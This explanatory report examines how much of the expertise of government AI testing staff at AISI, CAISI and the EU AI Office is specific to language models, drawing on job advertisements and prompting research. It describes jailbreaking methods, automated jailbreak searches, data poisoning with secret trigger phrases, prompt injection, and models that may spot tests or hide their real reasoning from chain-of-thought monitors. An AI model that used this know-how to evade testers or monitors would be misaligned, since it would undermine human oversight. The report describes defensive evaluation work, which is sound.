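# How Much of Government AI Staff's Expertise Is Specific to Language Models

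## Who are these staff, and what would count as a new kind of AI?

Since 2023, governments have been hiring technical staff to test the most advanced AI systems and tell ministers and security agencies what those systems can do. The European Union has also hired them to regulate the companies that build the systems. Nearly everything these staff test is a language model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Language models learn mainly by predicting text, take instructions in text and answer in text. The staff have become experts in this technology, but nobody knows how much of their expertise would still apply if the most capable AI came to work on different principles.

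The question matters in practice because the offices are small and took two or three years to build, and a government that had to rebuild one would have to do so just as an unfamiliar kind of system arrived. Most of the evidence comes from three of these offices, in London, Washington and Brussels.

### The three bodies

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is the best funded. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and it took its present name in February 2025. Its *About* page lists funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Its parent department, DSIT, says the institute has tested more than 30 advanced models.

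The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four of the staff in a government building on Parliament Square, trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. They asked in various ways, and the chatbot refused. Then they used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, until it produced a list of materials and a recipe. This is red-teaming, which means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would. The input that finally worked is a jailbreak, which makes a model give help its developer trained it to refuse. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. The staff then report what they found to the company, which tries to fix it.

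Other work includes evaluations, which are structured, repeatable tests of what an AI system can do or tends to do. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute (AISI) describes several sorts. The simplest are question sets. AISI has one for biology and one for chemistry, each with more than 280 open-ended questions, on which people with relevant doctorates score roughly 40 to 50%. In a harder test, the model must write a laboratory protocol, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. A language model grades the protocol from 1 to 10, and a grade below 5 means that an essential component is missing. To check that the grades were meaningful, AISI had some of the protocols tested in a real laboratory.

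Other studies measure uplift, which is how much better people do a task with an AI system than without it. In one, non-experts wrote protocols for recovering a virus. Those who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible protocol, compared with those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

AISI also tests agents. An agent is a language model inside software that lets it run a command, read the result, choose the next step and carry on until the task is finished. The staff put agents in sandboxes, isolated computing environments where they can act without reaching anything outside. According to The New York Times, the institute found in the spring of 2026 that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network far faster than a skilled human hacker, who would usually need 20 hours.

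AISI has no regulatory power, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it has no legal right to see a model. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked American companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished reviewing them. AISI regained access after 17 days.

The American counterpart, CAISI, is part of the standards agency NIST. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout the executive branch, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Super Intelligence* page. Since the end of that month, the center has called itself the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence,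 or CAISSI. The new name appears in NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, updated on 30 September, and Reuters was using it by 12 October in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

CAISI's mandate is to make voluntary agreements with developers, test for capabilities that threaten national security and assess foreign systems, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Its budget is only $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the figure at $15 million by including half of a two-year loan, and estimates that AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. That probably puts CAISI's headcount in the tens. In June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of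 models, so its recent work is harder to see than AISI's.

NIST lists six teams:

- Agent Security tries to hijack and jailbreak agents, and writes guidance on securing them.
- Cyber measures how well models find and exploit flaws in software.
- Chem/Bio builds and runs tests of chemical and biological capability.
- Frontier Assessment compares American and foreign systems and builds the infrastructure for large, fast evaluations.
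- Applied Systems studies what AI does in real workplaces, and checks whether the tests themselves measure what they are supposed to.
- Partnerships manages the agreements with companies and drafts guidelines.

The Chem/Bio team's description includes "biomolecular prediction and design". Many of the leading tools for that work are not language models, so at least one of these teams already covers some other kinds of AI. AISI says it "primarily" evaluates language models.

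The AI Office is the regulator of the three. It is part of the European Commission and enforces the EU's AI Act for general-purpose AI models, which in practice means large language models and what developers build on them. It can evaluate models, demand information and corrective measures from their makers, and apply sanctions, according to the Commission's *European AI Office* page. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told a member of the European Parliament in 2026 that the office had more than 140 staff. Over 40 of them worked in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, "particularly in cybersecurity", as Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The rest of the office includes lawyers, economists, policy specialists and administrators. Virkkunen also said that from August 2026 companies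 would have to answer the office's requests for information and, where necessary, open their models to it.

People and tools move between these places. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that one of the safety unit's early recruits came from AISI, and others from Google and the University of Oxford. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that several other national institutes, including one in the United States, use AISI's open-source testing software, Inspect. This is efficient, but it also means that staff across the offices have much the same training. If something else replaced language models, there would be no reason to expect one office to be ready when the others were not.

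### Five groups of skill

The staff's knowledge falls roughly into several groups. Prompting and jailbreaking is skill in wording requests and getting round refusals. It overlaps with elicitation, the work of getting a system to show its full ability in a test, since a badly prompted model can look weaker than it is. Evaluation engineering is the work of building tests, which includes writing tasks, setting up sandboxes, checking the graders, deciding how many times to repeat each task (usually ten at AISI) and calculating error bars. Machine-learning knowledge is an understanding of how the systems learn and why they behave as they do.

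Threat modelling has less to do with computers. A threat model is an explicit account of who could cause a harm, by what steps, and which step AI would make easier. Testing whether a chatbot can write a workable protocol makes sense only once somebody knows that writing one is an obstacle for an amateur. After the tests, staff need policy judgment to decide how worrying a score is, whom to tell, and what to ask of the company. Most of these people need more than one of the five skills, and the job advertisements mix them freely.

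### Three kinds of change

"A new kind of AI" could mean several things, and the answer for a given skill depends on which of them happens.

The mildest change is new internals, meaning a different architecture or training method in a system that still takes instructions and answers in text. One example is Gemini Diffusion, an experimental model Google showed in May 2025. An ordinary language model writes its answer one piece of a word at a time, left to right, whereas Gemini Diffusion starts from noise and refines a whole block of text in several passes. A user would mainly notice that it was fast. A model that reasoned in streams of numbers and put only its final answer into words would also belong in this category.

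A system has no text channel if its inputs, outputs and inner steps are mostly something other than text. One example is RFdiffusion, a protein-design model from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, which works on three-dimensional coordinates. A user might specify the part of a molecule that a new protein should bind to, and the model returns the backbone of a protein that might bind there. There is no conversation to steer or refusal to bypass. Another example is an agent trained only by trial and error, such as the programs that learned Go by playing against themselves.

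Today's developers mostly train a model, freeze it and release it, so a test in March still describes the model that people use in April. That would no longer be true of a system that kept learning in use. There are already small examples of this. In September 2025, the company behind the code editor Cursor described how it retrains its autocomplete model on which suggestions programmers accept and reject, and releases new versions several times a day. That model only completes code, but a general-purpose agent that learned this way could gain abilities within a week of its release that no tester had seen.

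A single system can combine all three. A robot that learned on the job from camera images, for example, would have new internals, lack a text channel and keep learning after release.

### Will anything replace language models?

Some eminent people think so, for different reasons. Yann LeCun founded Meta's AI research laboratory and left the company at the end of 2025 to start a rival venture, Advanced Machine Intelligence. He thinks text contains too little information about the world for AI to learn how the world works from it. He often compares language models with a four-year-old, who has taken in about 10^14 bytes through the eyes, roughly as much data as the text used to train the largest models. LeCun wants systems that learn from video and other sensor data to predict what will happen next. They would represent these predictions in a compressed internal form instead of words or pixels,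 and plan by predicting the results of possible actions.

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), argued in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that language models learn what a person would say, not what will happen. In his view, a model in ordinary use gets no feedback on whether it was right, so it can't keep learning while it works, as any animal does. He expects the systems that succeed language models to learn continually from their own experience, with no separate training phase.

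Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, bases this forecast on the human brain. Humans invented language, science and industry with no teacher to copy from. Byrnes doubts that language models can do this kind of open-ended learning, and expects somebody to find a learning algorithm that can. *Foom & Doom* (2025) adds that the change could come fast and with little warning, from a small group with modest computing power. This is the most awkward of the three forecasts for a government office, because it leaves hardly any time to retrain.

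Most of the people now building the leading systems take the other side. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that powerful AI would probably resemble today's language models in form, though its architecture or training might differ. The AI Security Institute (AISI) leans the same way, calling it "plausible" that the present trend will lead within years to artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across all kinds of tasks.

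This side's best argument is the trend in what models can do. In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 5% of AISI's software tasks that would take a person at least an hour, and by mid-2025 they completed over 40%. The length of the cyber tasks they could manage was doubling about every eight months. AISI warns that its report is not a forecast, and past progress can't show where progress will stop. Still, these results are strong evidence against the cruder version of the sceptics' case, that systems trained on text should have stalled at long practical tasks by now. Developers also now train language models by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as whether a program runs. This partly answers Sutton's point about feedback, because the model can learn from whether its answers are right during training, though not after release.

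The main question is therefore whether developers can fix the gaps that LeCun, Sutton and Byrnes point to while still building on language models. Even if they can, the resulting systems may not look much like what AISI tests today. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes developers reaching superhuman AI by extending language models. Its fictional systems begin to receive new training every day, and later think in numbers that people cannot read. These changes count as learning after release and new internals under the definitions above, even though the scenario never replaces language models with another kind of AI.

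The loss of the text channel differs from the other changes. In general-purpose AI, it would happen only if someone like LeCun or Sutton is right. But testers could also face it if the dangerous system were a specialised one, such as a protein designer, and that could happen whoever is right about general intelligence.

### Carrying over, becoming useless, misleading

A skill carries over to a changed kind of AI if it would still serve its purpose without substantial retraining. Two weeks spent learning new software would not count as substantial retraining, but a year spent learning a new subject would. A skill's purpose is distinct from the method currently used to achieve it. For example, the purpose of jailbreaking is to find out whether a determined person could get dangerous help from a system, and clever wording is only the current way of doing so.

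A skill that fails the test may become useless or misleading. Clever wording would be useless against a system that takes only coordinates, but staff would notice quickly because they would get no results. A misleading skill is worse, because staff would still get results, but the results would be wrong. For example, testers can learn to read a language model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, for signs that the model has recognised a test and is behaving accordingly. A later model might do its real reasoning in numbers and still write a few tidy paragraphs for the reader. An experienced tester who found nothing suspicious in those paragraphs would pass the model, perhaps with more confidence than a newcomer would have.

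A skill can remain useful after some changes in AI but not others. A well-built question set may work well on a model with new internals, but be useless for testing a model that designs proteins. It may also find no problems in a system that then learns something dangerous a few days after the test.

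## What do governments ask for when they hire?

Job advertisements are the most direct public record of what these offices think their staff need to know. Readers can check whether each listed skill would still matter if the AI worked differently. The count below covers five advertisements from 2026: three from AISI, one from CAISI and one from the AI Office. About a tenth of the skills listed are specific to language models on a strict count, and about a third on a looser one. Some of these staff go on to do work that is much more specific to language models.

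### The counting rule

A requirement counts as specific to language models if it would be pointless for an AI system that neither reads nor writes text, such as one that designs proteins. A system with new internals, or one that keeps learning after release, would be a poor comparison because it could still take instructions in text, so hardly any requirement would become pointless.

Each bullet point in an employer's list of wanted skills counts as one line. A line that covers several skills counts as specific if any one of them would be pointless without language models, which tends to raise the count. A line that mentions a language-model tool only as an example of something broader doesn't count as specific.

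The looser rule adds skills that would have some use elsewhere but an applicant today has almost certainly learned on language models. One example is research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Alignment would matter for any powerful AI, but someone who took it up in the past three years has probably studied it in language models.

### The Misuse Red Team

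In September 2026 the AI Security Institute was recruiting for the team that tries to get around the safeguards on leading models. Its *Misuse Red Team* advertisement lists ten qualities. The first is hands-on research experience with language models, such as training or evaluating them, and the other nine don't mention language models.

Seven of the other lines are plainly general. AISI wants publications at leading machine-learning conferences, production-quality code, experience maintaining complex products, an interest in mentoring, a sense of mission, and the ability to pursue one's own research ideas. It also wants experience in AI security or in "red teaming against any kind of system", so someone who had spent years testing the security of bank networks would qualify.

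The last two lines are borderline. One is for clean research code, with experience of "ML frameworks like PyTorch or evaluation frameworks like Inspect". PyTorch is a general library for building neural networks, while AISI built Inspect for testing language models. Experience with either is enough, so the line is general under the strict rule and specific under the looser one. The other is for work on alignment or on AI control, which means preventing an AI system from doing damage even if it is trying to. For this post, one line in ten is therefore specific to language models under the strict rule, and three in ten are under the looser one.

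The rest of the advertisement gives a very different impression. AISI is looking for people who can attack and protect "systems based on large language models", or who have done other research on the most advanced of these models. Three of the four sample projects are about them as well:

- attacking safeguards automatically, for example by having one language model write the attacks on another;
- detecting from a series of separate interactions that somebody is developing a jailbreak;
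- data poisoning, in which an attacker plants examples in a language model's training data so that, for instance, a secret phrase later switches off its safeguards.

Only the fourth project, testing safeguards and writing reports that developers can act on, would have the same description for any kind of AI.

### The AI Office

The European Commission's July call, *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), is for about 40 contract staff to join during 2027 if the budget allows. It covers technology specialists, lawyers, operations staff and paralegals, but mentions language models only in the profile for technology specialists. The Commission has sought a similar mixture from the start. In May 2024 it sought 20 national experts on loan from member states, and only six of those posts were for technology specialists (European Commission, 2024).

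The 2026 call divides the technology specialists into ten sub-profiles, each with a list of skills in brackets. Applicants need to fit only one sub-profile. Two of the lists include skills specific to language models. The list for machine-learning specialists includes "LLMs and generative AI" (LLM stands for large language model) and natural-language processing, the older name for getting computers to handle human language. The list for AI safety specialists includes "prompt injections and jailbreaking". A prompt injection is text that an attacker plants, such as on a web page, to hijack an agent that reads it. The other eight sub-profiles cover software engineers, social scientists, security specialists, project managers, auditors, experts on particular risks, experts on chips and data centres, and forecasters.

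Two in ten is arguably too high. The bracketed skills for machine-learning specialists also include computer vision, and eight of the nine for safety specialists would still make sense for a system that doesn't take in or produce text. An office that regulated protein-design systems would want to hire both kinds of specialist. If each bracketed skill counts separately, only three of about 47 are specific to language models, though the total depends on how one splits the longer phrases.

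The looser rule counts two more sub-profiles as specific to language models, bringing the total to four in ten. Security specialists may need experience in "offensive capability assessment", and the AI systems that can hack into networks today are agents built on language models. The risk experts may specialise in "harmful manipulation", which a chatbot carries out in words.

### The other three posts

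The AI Security Institute's Model Transparency team studies whether tests and monitoring remain reliable as models become harder to read. Its advertisement, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, closed in June 2026 and has 22 lines covering two roles. Three of those lines are specific to language models under the strict rule. Research scientists must have hands-on experience with language models, and engineers must have worked with them at scale. Knowing the current methods of aligning them helps a scientist's application.

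The looser rule raises the count to 13, the highest of any post. Most of the additions are specialisms within AI safety, such as interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Interpretability methods can work on other neural networks, but AISI wants people who have applied them to very large models, and today those are nearly all language models.

The security engineering post is at the other extreme, with none of its 13 lines specific to language models under either rule. In this advertisement, *Frontier Research Engineer, Security*, the AI Security Institute seeks someone to protect its own computers. The job requires good Python, experience with cloud services and an instinct for how systems break. A practical understanding of the risks of AI is desirable but not required.

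In February 2026, CAISI advertised for its Frontier Assessment team, which compares American and foreign systems. The team's staff therefore spend much of their time on language models, but NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026) doesn't mention language models in the duties or qualifications. They appear only in the application rules, which require candidates to certify that they did not use one to answer the written questions. The lower of the two grades has seven requirements. Four are attention to detail, customer service, oral communication and problem solving. The other three are an understanding of machine learning or software engineering, experience of AI research or of building software, and experience of working in a technical team.

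| Post | Lines | Specific | Specific, looser rule | Sample projects or duties about language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, misuse red team | 10 | 1 | 3 | 3 of 4 |
| AI Security Institute, model transparency | 22 | 3 | 13 | 2 of 4 |
| AI Security Institute, security engineering | 13 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 9 |
| NIST, frontier assessment | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 5 |
| European Commission, technology specialists | 10 | 2 | 4 | 0 of 4 |
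| All five | 62 | 6 (10%) | 20 (32%) | |

The totals depend heavily on which posts happened to be open. Without the Model Transparency post, the looser count would fall from 32% to 18%. Including the AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer, AISI* advertisement would also lower both totals. It is undated, but it uses the institute's name, which places it in February 2025 or later. None of its 14 criteria mentions language models, and only one, for research experience in AI safety, evaluation or interpretability, counts under the looser rule.

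### Why the lists are more general than the work

For the Misuse Red Team, one line in ten is specific to language models, but three projects in four are about them. For Model Transparency, the figures are three lines in 22 and two projects in four. One of those two projects is to measure how well a monitor can follow a model's chain of thought, which would not apply to a system that didn't write one.

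Part of the gap arises because counting lines gives a sense of mission the same weight as years of research on language models. AISI surely doesn't weigh them equally. The Model Transparency post requires experience with language models for both roles. A specialist in protein models who had never worked with a language model would fail that requirement, however well they did on the other lines.

The rest of the gap probably reflects how these offices recruit. They look for good researchers and engineers, and assume they can learn the details of the current technology on the job. AISI's interest in red-teamers from any field suggests that it sees attacking systems as a general talent. The recruits' work then depends on what companies are releasing, which for now is language models.

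The duties listed for the American and European posts never mention language models. But the Commission wants its technology specialists to evaluate "general-purpose AI models", which in practice means language models. The zeros for these two posts in the last column of the table therefore reflect the wording of the duties and are weak evidence of what the daily work involves.

A recruit who arrives with mostly general skills may thus spend the next two or three years working almost entirely on language models. If the technology changed, the skills that got the person hired would mostly still be useful, but the experience that distinguishes a seasoned tester from a new one would be more likely to become obsolete.

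At least one team has a wider brief. AISI lists "changes in model architectures" among the reasons oversight may be getting harder, and assigns its Model Transparency team to study them. So the institute already employs some people to watch for changes in how models work internally, although it recruits them for their knowledge of current models' internals.

### Managing AI agents, and other changes since 2024

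The most novel requirement in the 2026 posts is the ability to "build, supervise and orchestrate AI agents" while checking the quality of what they produce, which has little to do with testing. The AI Security Institute (AISI) requires this for both Model Transparency roles, and skill with AI coding tools is a further advantage for engineers. AISI evidently expects these staff to delegate a good deal of programming and experimental work to agents.

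This skill is hard to classify because the agents are built on language models but are the tester's tools, not the thing being tested. Somebody testing a protein designer could also have a coding agent write the test software, so the requirement is general under the strict rule. Under the looser rule, it counts as specific to language models because people learn it by working with today's agents and seeing how they behave and what mistakes they make. If the agents changed, some of that knowledge would go out of date, but a good manager's habit of checking work before relying on it would still be useful.

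AISI's research advertisements from 2024 contain nothing similar. The AI Safety Institute's *Research Scientist / Research Engineer* (June 2024) has 14 lines, two of them specific to language models. One is for a comprehensive understanding of language models such as GPT-4. The other is for knowledge of training, prompting and "scaffolding" the latest systems (scaffolding is the software around a model that turns it into an agent). The institute's *Research Engineer* advertisement from the same year has almost the same line, and its other eight lines are general.

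In the two 2024 research advertisements, three of the 23 lines (13%) were specific to language models. In the two dated research posts of 2026, four of the 32 lines were, which also rounds to 13%. Under the looser rule, the 2024 figure stays the same but the 2026 figure rises to half. A likely reason is that the field has matured. Employers can now ask for people who have run alignment evaluations or built interpretability tools, whereas few people had done either in 2024. But the comparison is rough, because the 2024 posts were for researchers across the whole institute and the 2026 posts were for two specialised teams. Prompting no longer appears in the lists.

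Some early posts did not require experience with language models. An advertisement for a platform engineer on the job site Jobijoba listed familiarity with them as "helpful but not required". In January 2024 the AI Safety Institute described ten openings, from head of engineering to front-end developer, in a sentence or two each without using the term "language model".

The AI Office's recruitment wording became more specific over time. Its first call for technology specialists, which opened in March 2024, required a master's degree in computer science, engineering or another relevant field and at least a year's technical experience, according to *The AI Office is hiring*, a summary on artificialintelligenceact.eu, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute runs. Experience in model evaluation, including alignment and red-teaming, was an advantage. Neither this summary nor ERA Portal Austria's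 *European AI Office seeks technology specialists* (2024) mentions language models. That call and a second one in July 2024 brought in 27 technology specialists, Transformer reports. By 2026 the Commission was naming language models, prompt injections and jailbreaks. The office was about to start enforcing the law against the companies that make these models, and may simply have had a clearer idea of the work.

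### What the count cannot show

A job advertisement describes the person an employer hopes to hire and leaves out most of what that person will learn after starting. The AI Security Institute tells applicants for its security engineering post that it expects their security expertise to "grow on the job". The same must be true of red-teamers, who may learn more about jailbreaks in their first few months than they knew at the interview.

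The wording is also an unreliable guide to what an employer means. "LLM" is often shorthand for the most advanced AI of the day, and a manager who writes it may not mean to exclude other kinds of AI. "AI systems" can likewise be shorthand for language models. NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*, a December 2025 notice for a research scientist at CAISI, lists nine duties, all about "AI" in general. CAISI does sometimes distinguish between language models and other AI. It has had one biology post mainly for testing language models and another for testing biological AI models.

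The vocabulary can also change for political reasons. When CAISI became CAISSI, NIST replaced "AI" with "SI" throughout its team descriptions. The Agent Security team now red-teams "SI agent systems", but the work requires the same skills as before. None of the six teams was hiring at the time, so there were no new American posts to add to the count.

Civil-service rules make the lists look more general. Under the UK Civil Service Commission's rules, an advertisement must list every criterion that the interviewers will use, as the AI Security Institute explained in an earlier version of the Misuse Red Team post. This may be why a sense of mission gets its own line. The requirements in the American post follow standards from the federal personnel office, which is why applicants for a job testing frontier AI must show experience of customer service.

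A rough correction for this is to leave out the 12 of the 62 lines that are about character, motivation or communication, which have little to do with technical skill. The specific share then rises from 10% to 12% under the strict rule and from 32% to 40% under the looser one, so most of what these employers list is still general.

A more serious limitation is that the rule identifies skills that would go to waste but not skills that staff would lack. One of AISI's advertisements suggests what those missing skills might be. In June 2024, on the same day as its general research post, the institute advertised for someone to test AI models made for biology and chemistry, including protein design tools. These models have no text channel.

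A language-model tester would recognise much of the list, including strong coding, experience with modern neural networks and with benchmarking models, and the ability to explain results to non-technical people. This supports the idea that the general lines apply beyond language models. But AISI also wanted a doctorate or equivalent experience in computational biochemistry, machine learning, protein design or a related field, and extensive knowledge of the relevant literature. For a research scientist, it preferred experience of designing laboratory experiments such as surface plasmon resonance, which measures how strongly molecules bind. A member of the Misuse Red Team could meet all ten of that team's criteria without knowing how to tell whether a newly designed protein would work.

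## How long does skill at prompting and jailbreaking last?

The job advertisements no longer list prompting as a skill, but the staff still do a lot of it. Prompting and jailbreaking depend on language more than the staff's other skills do. Particular tricks become outdated within a year or so, sometimes within six months, even though language models are still the dominant technology. The ability to find new tricks lasts longer, and it depends less and less on a feel for words.

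### What the craft consists of

If a model fails a dangerous task, either it lacks the ability or the tester prompted it poorly, and only the first is reassuring. Much of the skill lies in ruling out the second. The simplest way is to change the wording, for example by telling the model to plan before it answers or by putting two solved examples before the question. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025), from the AI Security Institute (AISI), lists other methods that have little to do with wording, such as giving the model a command line, taking the best of several answers, or having copies of the model criticise one another's work. AISI cites research in which such methods helped as much as training the model with five to twenty times more computing power. In its own cyber tests, AISI raised one model's success rate by nearly 10 percentage points after two weeks of work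 on the model's instructions and tools.

Testers sometimes have to prompt badly on purpose. If the worry is an inexperienced criminal, they should use prompts that such a person would write, and AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) suggests copying them from recordings of real novices.

A tester also has to recognise when a refusal hides an ability. In *Playing Pretend*, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) told Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was an expert in one subject and then asked it about another. It refused an average of more than 10 out of 25 times per question, usually on the grounds that it lacked the expertise. A tester who marked those refusals as wrong answers would have underestimated the model's ability in physics. This is one reason to read the full record of a test. A pass rate gives the share of tasks a model solved but not how it solved them,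 as AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out.

Finally, some companies add safeguards besides training models to refuse, such as separate programs that monitor the conversation and block dangerous answers. AISI's red team looks mainly for universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of harmful requests. The team has little interest in a single rude or alarming answer, because someone making a weapon would need help with many steps.

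### How fast prompting advice ages

The most direct evidence is *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026), which compared an older and a newer model from each of three developers. Each model wrote about 200 Python functions, first from a bare request and then with each of four prompting techniques, with three runs per prompt. Adding two worked examples helped GPT-3.5 Turbo write about 10% more functions correctly, but the gain was only about 3% for GPT-4o, which OpenAI released a little over a year later. Asking for step-by-step reasoning improved the older Mistral model's results by about 10% and made the newer one's about 4% worse.

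Other techniques followed a different pattern. Worked examples hurt the older Qwen model and slightly helped its successor. A more elaborate technique, showing the model wrong explanations alongside right ones, improved all three newer models by 6 to 12%. The exact figures deserve little weight, because a 3% gain amounts to two or three functions and all six models date from 2024 or earlier. But the reversals are a good reason to recheck every technique on every new model.

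Advice that once helped can also become harmful. In *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, Khan (2025) tested a strict prompt on school arithmetic problems, telling the model to use only the information given and no common sense. GPT-4o scored 97% with this prompt and 93% with a plain request to think step by step. In a problem about party bags for invited guests, GPT-4o without the strict rules adjusted twice for the guests who wouldn't turn up.

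With GPT-5, the strict prompt did worse than the plain one, 94.0% against 96.4%, and Khan thinks the rules made the newer model read the problems too literally. The evidence is weak, because the GPT-4o comparison used only 100 problems, each asked once. The GPT-5 version Khan lists is also dated ten months before OpenAI released GPT-5, so it is unclear which model Khan tested.

Some popular prompting advice may never have worked. Researchers at the Wharton School's Generative AI Labs tested several common tips in 2025, asking each question 25 or 100 times because a model's answers can vary. In *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) compared "please" with "I order you". The choice of phrase changed GPT-4o's accuracy on individual questions by up to 60 percentage points in either direction, but the differences averaged out across the full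 set of questions.

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) found in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you* that threatening five models or offering them money had no meaningful overall effect. Basil and colleagues tested six models and found that telling a model it was a world-class expert did not reliably help either, although Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all suggest assigning roles.

Lennart Meincke told Knowledge at Wharton that such roles matter "less today", which implies that they used to matter more. The Wharton tests can't confirm this because they included no model from before 2024. They do show how easily a tester can pick up a technique that doesn't work. Someone who tries a phrase on a few questions and adopts it because the scores rise has probably learned nothing. Testers can avoid this mistake by repeating the test many times, as they would need to with any other unpredictable system.

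Testers also have to decide how long to let the newest models work. In AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026), staff raised the limit on each cyber task from 2.5 million tokens (pieces of words) to 50 million. With the lower limit, the best models could complete tasks that would take a skilled person roughly 2 hours, with an 80% success rate. With the higher limit, that rose to roughly 14 hours. Older models gained less. A tester who wrote excellent prompts but kept to the usual 2024 limits would therefore badly underestimate a 2026 model.

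### How long a jailbreak lasts

Jailbreaks also go out of date because companies are trying to stop them from working. The AI Security Institute compared two leading models released six months apart. One of its experts used an already public attack to get the first model to answer forbidden questions about biology in 10 minutes. The second model took more than seven hours and required a new attack.

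Two models are too few to establish a trend. Xander Davies, who leads the red team, called the time taken a "pretty rough metric" in *State of Jailbreaks*, a December 2025 talk. Progress was also uneven. Davies said one model took about five hours to break on biological questions and about ten minutes on other harmful subjects, and that the latest models from different companies took anywhere from 30 minutes to five hours.

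Davies thinks these differences come from how much companies spend on particular defences, and that smarter models are not automatically harder to break. AISI's data support this. In a public competition to attack AI agents, models' scores on a hard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted. How fast a jailbreaker's knowledge goes out of date therefore depends largely on what a few companies spend on security, and old tricks keep working where nobody has paid to block them.

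In spring 2026, AISI's team spent six hours on OpenAI's newest chatbot, close to the seven hours of the earlier test, although this test covered a different subject, hacking. More recent results therefore don't show the time needed rising fortyfold every six months. But the best-defended models are expensive to attack. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated that the cost of reliably breaking a model varied more than a hundredfold across four leading ones. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack FAR.AI tried, and it found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000.

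AISI, by contrast, had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested by the end of 2025. Davies said his team developed more sophisticated attacks whenever the defenders improved. A single jailbreak may therefore work for only months, but with constant practice AISI has been able to produce new ones for as long as it has existed.

### From writing attacks to designing a search

The red team now uses software for much of its prompt writing. The New York Times saw it use one such algorithm to get the anthrax recipe. In February 2026 AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

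Somebody still has to design the search. Broadly, the software needs a way to vary its inputs, a score for how well each one did, and a rule for deciding which to pursue. The score is the easiest part to get wrong. If it counts every answer that isn't a refusal as a success, the search will find inputs that make the model comply but produce nonsense. Alexandra Souly and colleagues showed in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) that researchers had often overrated jailbreaks in this way, and that getting round a model's refusals tended to make its answers worse. AISI likewise warns that a model's willingness to answer is a poor guide to risk, because the answer may be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use.

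Designing a search and distrusting its score are much more general skills than writing a persuasive prompt, but much of the tooling is still specific to language models. For instance, a language model that writes attacks is useful only if the target reads text. People also still invent attacks themselves. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes research with AISI, several developers and the security company Gray Swan, based on a public contest to break into AI agents.

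### The passage from image classifiers

Some researchers have already carried this skill from systems without a text channel to language models. A government office today would worry about a move in the opposite direction.

In December 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues published *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, a paper about image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures. It showed that changes to a photograph too small for a person to notice could make a classifier mislabel it. An image altered to fool one network often fooled another. Over the following years, other researchers proposed defences, and a smaller group worked on breaking them.

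Nicholas Carlini was one of the most prolific of this second group. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven made the standard attacks fail without removing the underlying weakness. The researchers broke six of these completely and one partly. They argued that researchers should test a defence against an adaptive attacker, someone who knows how it works and designs an attack specifically for it. Cryptographers have followed a similar rule since the nineteenth century, assuming that the enemy knows the system.

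When Carlini and colleagues attacked chatbots in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), much of the old technique failed. With an image, an attacker can brighten a pixel very slightly, calculate whether this helps, and continue in the same direction. Text is made of separate pieces, so it can't be changed this gradually; no word lies a hundredth of the way from "cat" to "dog". The automated text attacks of the time were too weak to break the chatbots reliably, but the image attacks easily broke the chatbots that also accepted pictures.

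A month later Andy Zou and colleagues published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, which described an effective automated search over text for attacks. Zico Kolter, one of the co-authors, had spent years on defences for image classifiers. Attacks they developed on freely available models also worked on some commercial chatbots, much as Szegedy's altered images had fooled more than one network.

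Researchers working on images had mostly measured an attack's success by how small a change could fool the classifier. That measure no longer applied to jailbreaks, because a jailbreak prompt can look as odd as the attacker likes. Mathematical guarantees against small changes lost most of their relevance for the same reason.

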